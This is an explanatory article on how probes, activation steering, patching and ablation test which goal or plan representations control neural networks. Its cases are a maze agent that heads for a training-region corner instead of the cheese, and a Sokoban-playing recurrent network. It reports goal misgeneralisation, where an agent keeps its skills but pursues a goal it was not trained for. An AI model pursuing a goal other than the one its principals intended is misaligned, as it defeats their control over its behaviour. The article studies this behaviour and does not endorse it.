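# Priority among plan and goal representations in neural networks, and which of them steering can override

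## What it means for one internal representation to override another

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture of a maze or a line of text, into an output, such as a move or the next word, through many intermediate numbers called activations. In some trained networks, the activations carry information about how the network will move several steps from now, which route it will take, or what place or outcome it is heading for. An experimenter who finds such information can change it while the network runs, without retraining, and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. This is called steering.

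Steering often creates a conflict inside the network. For example, an edit may set the destination to the left-hand corner of a maze while other activations still encode a route to the right. The network's behaviour can follow only one of these representations, and the one it follows has priority. An early case, from 2023, was a maze agent with two competing goals. In 2024 and 2025, researchers claimed to find a hierarchy among the plan components of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. How much such findings mean depends on how the experimenters read and changed the activations, and on what they counted as success.

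### Reading activations

The activations at one place in a network form a vector, or list of numbers. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban on an 8×8 board. Each of its layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. Every square therefore has its own vector of 32 activations in each layer, where researchers can look for facts about that square alone.

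The usual tool is a linear probe. The experimenter records activation vectors h from many runs and labels each with a fact, such as whether a box will later leave a given square to the right. The experimenter then fits a vector p so that the product h·p (the sum of the products of matching entries) is high when the fact holds and low when it does not. If the fact has several possible values, the probe has one vector for each. Bush and colleagues needed five, for up, down, left, right and never, which makes 160 weights in all. A probe this small can compute little on its own. They also trained similar probes on the raw board, and these did far worse, which indicates that the network had done most of the computing.

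High probe accuracy shows that a representation contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers*, a 2021 review, makes this point in general terms, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves it with a tiny network. The network takes three numbers i, j and k, computes i+j, i+j+k and k, and outputs the middle value. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i+j from the first value without error, but replacing the 5 with 500 would leave the output at 9.

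Large models show a similar but less clear pattern. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth and falsehood in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations into simpler features. Some features that weighed heavily in the probe also weighed heavily in the model's own true-or-false answer, and removing these flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between the first two groups shrank when the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other (12.2% against 8.5%), so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

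### Changing activations

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe reads from its activations, researchers have to edit those activations. The simplest edit adds a fixed vector. Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for the value they wanted, such as "right", to the activations at a chosen square. In language models, a common choice is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. The weakness of a fixed vector is that it changes the probe's output by the same amount whatever the starting point. If the probe's vector is p = (3, 4), adding p always raises the output by 25, which is plenty if the output starts at 7 but far too little if it starts at −70.

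Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, therefore raised the probe output to a chosen level α by the smallest edit that reaches it:

h' = h + p·max(0, α − h·p)/‖p‖²

If h = (1, 1), p = (3, 4) and the target α is 30, the probe output is 3 + 4 = 7, which is 23 too low. The squared length of p, ‖p‖², is 9 + 16 = 25, and 23/25 is 0.92, so the edit adds 0.92 × (3, 4) = (2.76, 3.68). The result is h' = (3.76, 4.68), and its probe output is 11.28 + 18.72 = 30.

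This is the smallest edit that brings the probe output to 30, because any movement at right angles to p lengthens the edit without changing the output. Its length is 4.6, whereas changing only the second entry would require an edit of length 5.75. When a probe distinguishes several directions, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the outputs for the competing directions to zero. They report that on hard Sokoban levels they saw causal effects only with this more exact method.

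The edit's effect depends heavily on the level α. If α is below the present output, here 7, the formula changes nothing. If α is somewhat above it, the activations change but the behaviour may not. For example, a network that picks its highest-scoring move will still pick "up", which scores 2.0, if the edit raises the score for "right" only from 1.2 to 1.7.

If α is too large, steering disrupts the network because it produces activations unlike those the later layers were trained to handle. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models normal activations as lying on or near a low-dimensional surface and assumes that the rest of the network decodes them less reliably the further steering moves them from it. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues saw high values of α cause random actions. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified language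 model that the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as strength increases, and that the peak occurs at different strengths for different inputs. They found support for their predictions in eleven real language models. A fair comparison between two representations therefore requires a separate search for the best strength of each, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for their probes.

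Another way to intervene is to copy activations from a different run, which researchers call activation patching. The copied values are at least ones that the network really produced, though perhaps never in the new surroundings. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, worked with a language model that writes code, and in particular with its attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier in the text. They copied the output of selected heads from a run in which the model was about to write, say, a palindrome check in Python, and inserted it into an unfinished C++ program. When the copy came from the indentation before the code began, the model went on to write the same operation in C++ about 87% of the time. (A second language model did the judging, and it gave credit for partial matches.)

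Ablation removes information instead of replacing it. One version subtracts the component of h along the probe's direction, giving h − p·(h·p)/‖p‖². With the numbers above, this leaves (0.16, −0.12), and the probe output is exactly zero. If behaviour then gets worse, the network probably needed the information, provided the edit removed nothing else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns against concluding from unchanged behaviour that the network made no use of the information, because a second copy or another pathway may have compensated for the loss.

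Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked 122 attention heads from attending to the task description, and the model still wrote the next step of the program nearly as well as before. When they blocked 250, performance collapsed. But those 122 heads were enough for the model to keep working when the researchers blocked about 93% of the heads in the upper layers.

A failed edit is hard to interpret. The network may not use the representation, a spare copy may have compensated for the change, or the edit may have been too weak or too crude. As a precaution, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first tested steering at the point where a language model gives its answer, where steering should work if it works anywhere. Steering changed none of 400 answers there, so the paper drew no conclusion from that method either way.

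To show that one representation overrides another, an experimenter must first show that each changes behaviour when nothing opposes it. The experimenter then sets the two against each other, at strengths that work for each alone, and behaviour must follow one of them. A single failed edit is not enough evidence that one representation overrides another.

### Goals, plans and habits

In psychology, the ability to override other behavior is part of what "goal" means. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that can "rationally control or override otherwise non-rational behavior", including habits, and that combine with knowledge about the world. The classic test changes what an outcome is worth. Experimenters train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. The rat was pursuing the water if it stops going to the old place, and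 acting from habit if it keeps going there.

In neural networks, a goal representation is better defined as activations that encode the outcome or location the network is heading toward, as distinct from how it gets there. This definition leaves out overriding because including it would make the claim that goals have priority true by definition. Following the second half of Abel and Ho's description, we can test for a goal representation by editing it and checking whether the network reaches the new goal by means that suit its surroundings, as the coding model did when it carried out a Python intention in C++. Sen Sharma and colleagues also require that the state form before the action begins and last while the action continues.

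A plan representation encodes a series of steps, while a next-action representation encodes only the immediate move. For a representation to count as a plan, Taufeeque and colleagues require that a simple probe can predict future actions from it and that editing it changes those actions to match the edit. A heuristic, the counterpart of a habit, is a learned rule that favours some actions without computing their consequences.

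*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because a probe's results depend on the meaning that researchers assign to internal states. *Everyday robotic action* (de Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel, 2014) reviews an older dispute about whether purposeful behaviour requires stored goals. Botvinick and Plaut trained a small recurrent network to make tea and coffee, and it did so in an orderly way without any explicit goal. Cooper and Shallice replied that such a network can swap one method for another, such as flipping a pancake in the air or with a spatula, only if it has trained on both, whereas a system with a goal could treat them as equivalent from the start. Editing experiments cannot settle what counts as a goal, but they can test whether changing a given set of activations produces the flexible behaviour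 expected of a system with one.

### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

Researchers often say that a network's goals and plans form a hierarchy, a word that has already caused confusion in neuroscience. Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks*, count at least four uses of it there. Their main example is a famous diagram of the visual areas in the monkey brain. The diagram ranks the areas by the cortical layers in which their connections begin and end, but viewers tend to assume that it ranks them by their distance from the eye. The ranking predicts poorly when each area responds, and counting the steps from the eye works much better.

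One plan or goal representation can rank above another in three senses. The first is level of abstraction. Delivering a parcel is more abstract than taking the north corridor, which is more abstract than turning left. This ranking describes behaviour and does not imply that one level controls another. As de Kleijn and colleagues explain, "get a pan" consists of opening the cupboard, taking out the pan and so on, and a whole cannot cause its own parts. The second sense is order of computation, where the network builds one representation from another. The third is priority when two representations conflict.

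In an invented example, a warehouse robot's network represents a route and a destination, each either north (+1) or south (−1). It first sets the route by checking which corridor is clear, then derives the destination from the route. The robot drives north if route + 3 × destination is above zero and south if it is below, so the destination counts three times as much as the route. On an ordinary day both values are +1, the sum is 4, and the robot drives north.

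If an experimenter changes the destination to south after the network has computed both values, the sum becomes 1 − 3 = −2 and the robot goes south, so the destination has priority. If the route has the factor of 3 instead, the same edit gives 3 − 1 = 2 and the robot goes north, so the route has priority. In both versions, the destination is more abstract than the route, and the route comes earlier in the computation.

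The timing of an edit can also mislead. Suppose an experimenter keeps the original weights and changes the route to south before the network has derived the destination. The destination then becomes south too, the sum is −4, and the robot drives south even though the route carries the smaller weight. The route and destination never conflicted, because one edit changed both. If the experimenter also copies in the destination from an unedited run, the sum is −1 + 3 = 2 and the robot drives north. Ranking representations by editing them one at a time therefore risks mistaking early computation for priority.

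### One move or the whole route

Experiments also differ in what they count as success. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations at individual time steps and measured how often the agent's action changed accordingly. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution and counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level the long way. Their edits discouraged the short route at every step and encouraged the first move of the long one until the agent had made it.

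A steering success rate can refer to single moves or to whole routes, and one rate can't be substituted for the other. If an edit works on 90% of single moves and the failures are independent, it would carry a 20-move route from start to finish only about 12% of the time. But if two routes split at a single junction, changing the move there can determine the rest of the route.

A changed move may also have no lasting effect. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the Sokoban network, it usually formed a better one and followed that. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports a similar result for written reasoning. Edits greatly changed which answer a language model was about to mention, but only 0.5% of final answers changed, compared with 0.3% without any edit. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose a mechanism that could produce this in language models. They suggest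 that the model repeatedly works out its goal from the task description and the text so far, rather than carrying the goal forward from word to word. A single edit would therefore last only until the model next reads its instructions.

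## A maze agent with two competing goals, 2023

An early experiment with conflicting goals used an agent that moves a mouse through a maze to find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right, so moves toward the cheese were mostly also moves toward the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what the agent does when the cheese is elsewhere. It sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes ignores it and heads for the corner, and in some mazes reaches neither.

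Heading skilfully for the corner is an example of goal misgeneralisation. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this term for an agent that keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The wrong goal can come from an accident of training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze to find out why such agents tend to choose by colour when an object's colour and shape point to different goals. They found that the agents preferred colour because they had learned, arbitrarily, to detect the goal through one particular colour channel of the image.

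Di Langosco and colleagues also trained the network that Mini and colleagues examined. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and computes probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put. By the end of training, the agent reached the cheese in nearly every episode. Because the network has no memory, an edit to its activations lasts for only one step, so Mini and colleagues repeated their edits at every step.

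### When the cheese wins

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route from the agent's start at the bottom left to any other square. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and split at a junction, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region.

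The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. With three distances as features, it predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes that it had not been fitted to, which cuts the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. They also left out each distance in turn:

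| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

All three distances had negative weights, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. In one maze, the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese fairly near the corner, while in another it ignores cheese only two squares from its start.

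The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is more surprising, because only the number of steps would matter to an agent that assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounted both for delay. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese helps to trigger cheese-seeking. But this is the weakest of the three effects, because the straight-line distance and the number of steps usually rise together (correlation 0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate. The team also ran the regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, including the main one. The weights for the number of steps and for the distance from cheese to corner were negative in all 13, but the weight for the straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in only nine.

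### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that corresponds to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found eleven channels that track its location. Channel 55, for example, has positive values around the cheese and mostly negative values elsewhere.

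To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a run in another maze, a form of activation patching they call resampling. If the channels affect behaviour only by encoding the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour, however different the walls are. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other location.

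In 200 mazes, resampling these channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The gap shows that the network uses the cheese location in these channels, and the 11% shows that they also carry something else that affects behaviour. The 40% is harder to interpret because a new cheese location does not always require a new move. The new location may lie along the same branch as the old one, or in a part of the maze where the agent would ignore real cheese too.

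Mini and colleagues found a weaker result when they averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Resampling the eleven tracking channels from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Moving the cheese therefore increased the change only for the tracking channels, but resampling them disturbed behaviour more than resampling random channels even when the cheese stayed in the same place. The team suspects that it had picked channels with large effects in general. An average over all squares also doesn't show whether the changes fall at the few junctions that determine where the agent ends up.

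### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues next set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen target. This was about nine times the channel's normal value near real cheese, which is around 0.6. The agent often went to the target and ignored the real cheese. In other cases it ignored the target, just as the unedited agent sometimes ignores cheese.

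To measure this across whole mazes, the team removed the cheese, edited the activations for each open square in turn, and computed a score for the route from the start to that square. If the route has t steps and the agent takes the correct step i with probability pᵢ, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Mini and colleagues' score, the normalised path probability, is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, so it does not fall merely because a route is longer. On 13×13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each. They tuned the strength separately for the two methods.

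The average scores of 0.647 and 0.695 allow a comparison between the two edits, but they do not show how often the agent reached the target location. Suppose a ten-step route has nine steps that the agent takes with probability 0.99 and one junction where it turns the right way with probability 0.01. The agent would follow this route without a mistake less than 1% of the time, yet the score would be 0.63.

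Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. Part of the gap may arise simply because enlarging one number per channel crudely copies the pattern that real cheese produces.

### Why steering weakens away from the corner route

The edits worked best for targets on or near the route from the start to the top-right corner. In a test on 100 mazes with the seven most effective channels, the average score was about 0.9 for targets on that route but below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. The edits raised the score at every distance, but far from the route the effect was often too small to determine where the agent went.

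This is probably because the edit adds a new attraction without removing the old one. Both attractions favour the same moves if the target lies on the way to the corner. If the target lies down a side branch, they conflict after the turn-off, where every step towards the target is a step away from the corner.

An example with invented numbers shows how this lowers the score. At each step, the agent chooses between going on and turning back. The edit adds 2 to the score of the move towards the target, and the learned tendency adds 3 to the score of the move towards the corner. If one move's score is higher than the other's by x, the agent makes that move with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Before the turn-off, both influences favour the same move, so it leads by 5 and the agent makes it 99% of the time. After the turn-off, they favour opposite moves, so the move towards the target trails by 1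 and the agent makes it only 27% of the time. For a 20-step route with 2 steps after the turn-off, the path score is 0.87. With 10 steps after the turn-off, it falls to 0.52, although neither influence has changed in strength.

In the real network, the attraction of the cheese probably also varies with its location. In the regression, real cheese has less influence when it is far from the corner, and an edit that imitates cheese would share that weakness. The resampling experiments also suggest this, because when Mini and colleagues copied the channels from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. The published results do not separate the effect of the cheese's location from that of the opposition along the route.

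*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023), a follow-up on the same network, looked for the competing influences in its last convolutional layer. Channel 121 in that layer tends to have high values when the route to the cheese leads up. When its values were high in mazes like those used in training, the cheese was almost always in that direction, and the agent went up. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went up in 95% of mazes with high values, but usually did not find the cheese. Modifying this channel in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the agent found it from 40% to 52%.

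*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* proposes an explanation similar to the sum above. Many components each add to the total for a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and the agent makes the move with the larger total. The modest gain from modifying channel 121 is consistent with this explanation, because many other channels also contribute to the total.

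In this agent, neither goal has priority everywhere in the maze. An edit to the cheese's location can succeed near the corner route but fail far from it, even at the same strength. This suggests that, where the edit fails, it is weaker than the pull towards the corner.

### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent with vectors that cover all 32,768 activations at the same point in the network. To make a cheese vector, they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times, and took the difference:

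cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this vector at every step. At the starting square, the result is trivial because the subtraction exactly restores the activations for a maze without cheese. The activations also depend on the mouse's position, so once the mouse has moved, the match is no longer exact and the effect is hard to predict. Even so, over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the probability of turning towards the corner rose. Random vectors with entries of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent instead.

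Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect, although it should have made cheese-seeking more likely if the vector carried a general motivation to seek cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Both results suggest that subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese at one location. Adding it would then do little, because the network already detects the cheese. In several mazes, subtracting the vector led to the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture, but in a few it did not.

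Turner (2023) made a second vector, for the top-right corner, by taking the activations for a maze altered to have an open path into that corner and subtracting those for the original maze. Grietzer had noticed that such a path draws the agent more strongly to the top right. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, and in some mazes the agent now reached the corner where it had previously stopped short. In some mazes the effect grew as Turner added larger multiples of the vector. Behaviour stayed roughly reasonable even at ten times the vector, but at higher multiples the action probabilities became meaningless. The vector often worked in mazes other than the one used to make it. Subtracting it did little, and Turner could not explain why.

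When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the agent both ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They were surprised that the two changes did not interfere, since the network had not been trained to handle either. But this combination does not test priority, because both changes favour the corner over the cheese. Adding the cheese vector could not counteract the top-right vector, because adding it had almost no effect.

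### Several goals or one complicated goal

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines how strongly each one influences its moves. This fits shard theory, an account of learned values that Turner helped to develop. In shard theory, training produces a collection of separate influences on decisions ("shards"), each of which becomes active in situations like those in which it earned reward. Cheese near the top-right corner resembles the training mazes, so it should attract the agent more than cheese at the bottom left, and it does. Two goals may not be enough, either. In some mazes the agent settles well below the top-right region, where there is neither cheese nor corner. (An agent trained in 2026 to collect keys in a fixed order has several goals by design.)

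The main alternative is that the agent has a single goal with a more complicated formula. The team suggested one in which the agent gains a little value at every step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, and discounts later gains. Such an agent might also pass up cheese far from the corner, because fetching it would delay the gains from being near the corner. This could explain the strongest result in the regression without switching between goals. It could not easily explain why the straight-line distance to the cheese matters in addition to the number of steps, but the evidence for that effect is the weakest.

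The interventions give clearer evidence than the statistics that several influences shape the agent's behaviour. Subtracting the cheese vector nearly eliminated cheese-seeking but left the agent able to navigate to the corner, so the network can pursue one destination without the other. This does not show whether the trained agent weighs the two consistently, as a single formula would require.

### Belief or motivation

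When the team first published its results online, a reader questioned the description of channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. The channel might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Editing it might then mislead the agent about the cheese's location without changing its goals, just as a person who walks to the wrong shelf because someone has moved the label still wants the same product.

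A similar objection applies to the top-right vector. A reader of Turner's post pointed out that the vector comes from comparing a maze that has a path into the corner with one that does not, so adding it may make the network act as if such a path existed. An agent that already valued getting as far up and to the right as possible would then head for the corner more often, without any change in its values.

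The authors gave two replies to the objection about channel 55. First, they said "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a target that is normally where the cheese is. On this view, moving the target is one way of changing the motivation, and any motivation must consist of simple operations that look unmotivated individually. Second, they said the cheese-tracking channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to work only in certain parts of the maze. The authors took this to mean that each channel feeds a slightly different cheese-seeking computation that operates under its own conditions.

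The first reply depends on a broad definition of motivation. The authors conceded to the critic that editing a belief would not reliably control the behaviour of a more capable agent with complicated plans, because the same belief could lead to many different actions. Turner defended a similarly broad sense of "wants" for the top-right vector, in which an agent wants something if the network steers towards it in some contexts. He accepted that this description might need to change.

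Much of the evidence supports the critic. The cheese vector is tied to a location, and adding it does not increase cheese-seeking. *Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024), another follow-up on the same network, removed the walls from the maze and trained probes to detect whether cheese was present. The probes were perfectly accurate in most layers, wherever the mouse was, and 90% accurate even at the output that determines its moves. Yet the cheese changed the agent's behaviour only when the mouse was fairly near it. The cheese's effect on the network's activations was strongest in the later layers and shrank sharply once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

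Channel 55 therefore only partly fits the definition of a goal representation. Editing it redirects the agent, which then finds a suitable route to the new target. But the channel tracks the cheese even when the agent ignores it, so it encodes a possible destination, not necessarily the one the agent is heading for. To find a motivation separate from this belief about the cheese's location, an experimenter would have to leave the encoded location alone and change how strongly the later layers respond to it. The change to channel 121 came closest, but that channel promotes moving up, which can lead to either the cheese or the corner.

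## Sokoban probes and the claim of a hierarchy, 2024 to 2025

The edits to the maze agent changed where it was heading, and the rest of the network computed the route. Taufeeque and colleagues compared several parts of a plan in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, using separate probes for the routes of the boxes, the route of the player, the next box and the next target. Steering the routes of the boxes had by far the largest effect. They concluded from this result, and from a few simple levels they designed, that the parts of the plan form a hierarchy.

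### Rules that make some mistakes permanent

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") in 1981. The player walks around a warehouse one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. A push works only if the square beyond the box is free, and the player cannot pull boxes. The aim is to get every box onto a target. Most levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets.

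Because the player cannot pull, some pushes are irreversible. To push a box away from a wall, the player would have to stand where the wall is. A box that reaches the top wall can therefore only slide left or right, and if there is no target along that wall, the level is unsolvable. A box in a corner cannot move at all. Other mistakes become apparent only later, such as a box that blocks the only corridor to another box. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists do not expect to find a method that solves all large levels quickly.

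A plan for the boxes differs from a plan for the player. Suppose the player stands to the left of a box that has to go two squares right and then one square up. After pushing it right twice, the player has to walk around the box to push it up from below. The box's route is right, right, up, while the player's route is right, right, down, right, up. The box's route largely determines what the player must do, but it does not specify how the player gets around the box, which depends on which squares are blocked, or the order in which the player moves the four boxes.

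### A network that plays better with extra time

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the kind of network that the later Sokoban studies used. The network learns by trial and error, with no built-in game rules or search method. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it gets onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

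The DRC(3,3) version has three layers with memory and runs all of them three times before each move, for a total of nine layer updates. Each layer's memory is a set of grids laid out like the board. To update the values for a square, a layer combines the current picture of the board with its own memory of that square and the squares around it, so information about a route can spread from square to square. The layers also receive a summary of the whole board, which lets some information travel faster. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue working on an unfinished plan.

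After a billion steps of training, the DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while a ResNet, a large network without memory, solved 96%. To test whether the DRC could use extra time, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running on the same picture. Performance improved by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, each of which a weaker network had failed ten times. A simpler memory network whose memory was not laid out like the board did not improve.

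Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, for two billion steps and found a similar benefit. Six extra steps at the start raised the share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. It solved 6.9% of the levels only with the extra steps and 2.2% only without them. Further steps did not help on average, although one level from a human-made collection needed 128.

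In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a plain-language account of the study, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) suggest that the extra steps allow the agent to avoid pushes that bring a quick reward but make the level unsolvable. In levels that the agent solved with six extra steps but not with none, it took longer to get the first three boxes onto targets when it had the extra steps. In one such level, the agent without extra steps began by moving a box that it did not need to move yet, and then blocked a second box while pushing a third to its target. With the extra steps, it dealt with the third box first and solved the level.

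The agent also sometimes walks in a loop before it pushes anything. The team replaced each loop of N steps with N steps of standing still, and in 82% of cases no new loop began during the next N steps. The loops therefore seem to give the network more time to compute, although each step carries a small penalty.

A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box* asked whether the network uses this time to plan. The extra updates might just let it analyse the picture more thoroughly, as extra layers would in a network without memory. Success rates cannot distinguish these explanations, because either process would raise them. The first version of the study, from July 2024, analysed only behaviour, so it could not answer the question. In later versions, the team trained probes on the network's activations.

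### Four probes and their effects

The team collected activations while the network played hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each because the plan might still be forming. It then trained linear probes to predict several facts about the future. The box-direction probe predicts which way a box will leave each square, and the agent-direction probe predicts how the player will move at each square. The next-box probe identifies the box that the player will push next, and the next-target probe identifies the next target that will receive a box.

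Taufeeque and colleagues judged the probes by their F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50% has an F1 score of about 62%. Accuracy would be misleading here because most squares will never have a box pushed off them. If only 5 of 100 squares will, a probe that always predicts "no push" is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

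The box-direction probe could predict actions about 50 steps ahead, and its predictions improved over the first few steps of a level. Its F1 score rose by 1.40 points per step while the agent was walking in loops, compared with 0.84 points at similar times in levels without a loop. This supports the idea that the network uses the loops to work on its plan.

However, the probes did not rule out the alternative explanation that the network is analyzing the picture more thoroughly. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a box-direction probe on a ResNet, and it reached an F1 score of 84.5% when it could read all the layers. The ResNet's plan did not improve from step to step, because a network without memory has to compute its plan again at each step. Many layers of processing within a single step can evidently produce a long plan, so planning and a more thorough analysis of the picture may be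 the same thing.

The team measured the effect of each representation by steering the DRC with the method described earlier, which raises a probe's output to a chosen level. The average effect is the success rate across all edits, while the best-case effect counts only the most favourable edit in each situation. For example, if an experimenter tries three alternative directions and the network follows one of them, the average effect in that situation is 33% and the best-case effect is 100%. Both figures are useful in a game with irreversible moves, because many of the alternatives will be bad moves.

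| Probe | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Box-direction edits worked about seven times as often as agent-direction edits on average, and four times as often in the best case. The four probes rank in the same order on both measures, but the last three are close together, so the clearest result is the gap between box directions and the rest. The team tuned the strength for each probe, so a poor choice of strength is unlikely to explain this gap.

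The risk of making a level unsolvable does not explain the gap either. A bad push can do this, but a wrong step across empty floor only wastes time. If this risk were why edits failed, edits to the player's route should have succeeded more often than edits to the boxes' routes.

### The levels behind the claim

The hierarchy claim appears in an appendix to a later, expanded version of the paper. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the agent gives priority to box directions when they are available and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. They call this a "hierarchy of planning components". They rely on the measurements in the table and on simple levels they built to see what each kind of steering could do.

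One of these levels offers the player two equally good routes, one to the left and one to the right. Without any edit, the agent went three steps to the right, returned to the start and then took the left-hand route. The team then used the agent-direction probe to write one of the routes into the activations, on the first step only. The agent followed whichever route was written, and when that was the left-hand one, it no longer made the detour to the right.

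Agent-direction steering can therefore determine a whole route, even though its average effect on single moves is only 7.1%. The two routes were equally good, so once the agent had started along one, the network had no better plan to return to. The agent's detour also suggests that the network's own plan was unsettled, in which case a small push would be enough to determine the route.

The team found that in levels with more possible routes, agent-direction steering had less influence and box-direction steering guided the agent better. In a nearly empty level, they used the box-direction probe to prescribe an indirect route for a box, and the agent followed it for four steps while the edit was active. When the team removed the edit on the fifth step, the agent took a simpler route instead of finishing the prescribed one.

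The two levels cannot show that either agent directions or box directions have priority, because they differ in the quality of the available routes as well as in the probe. In the first level, which offered two equally good routes, a single edit to agent directions had a lasting effect. In the second, which offered a better route than the prescribed one, four edits to box directions did not. To compare the two representations, the team would have needed to steer both in the same level, towards routes of equal quality.

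### Abstraction does not predict the effect

The measurements do not fit the natural reading of "hierarchy", in which more abstract parts of the plan control more concrete ones. The next target is the most abstract and goal-like of the four facts, since it concerns where a box will end up and not how it gets there, yet it has the weakest average effect, at 4.6%. The other average effects, in order of increasing concreteness, are 5.5% for the next box, 49.3% for the route of the boxes and 7.1% for the individual steps of the player.

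Abstraction alone therefore does not predict which edits succeed, but for three reasons, this result does not show that goals have little influence in this network.

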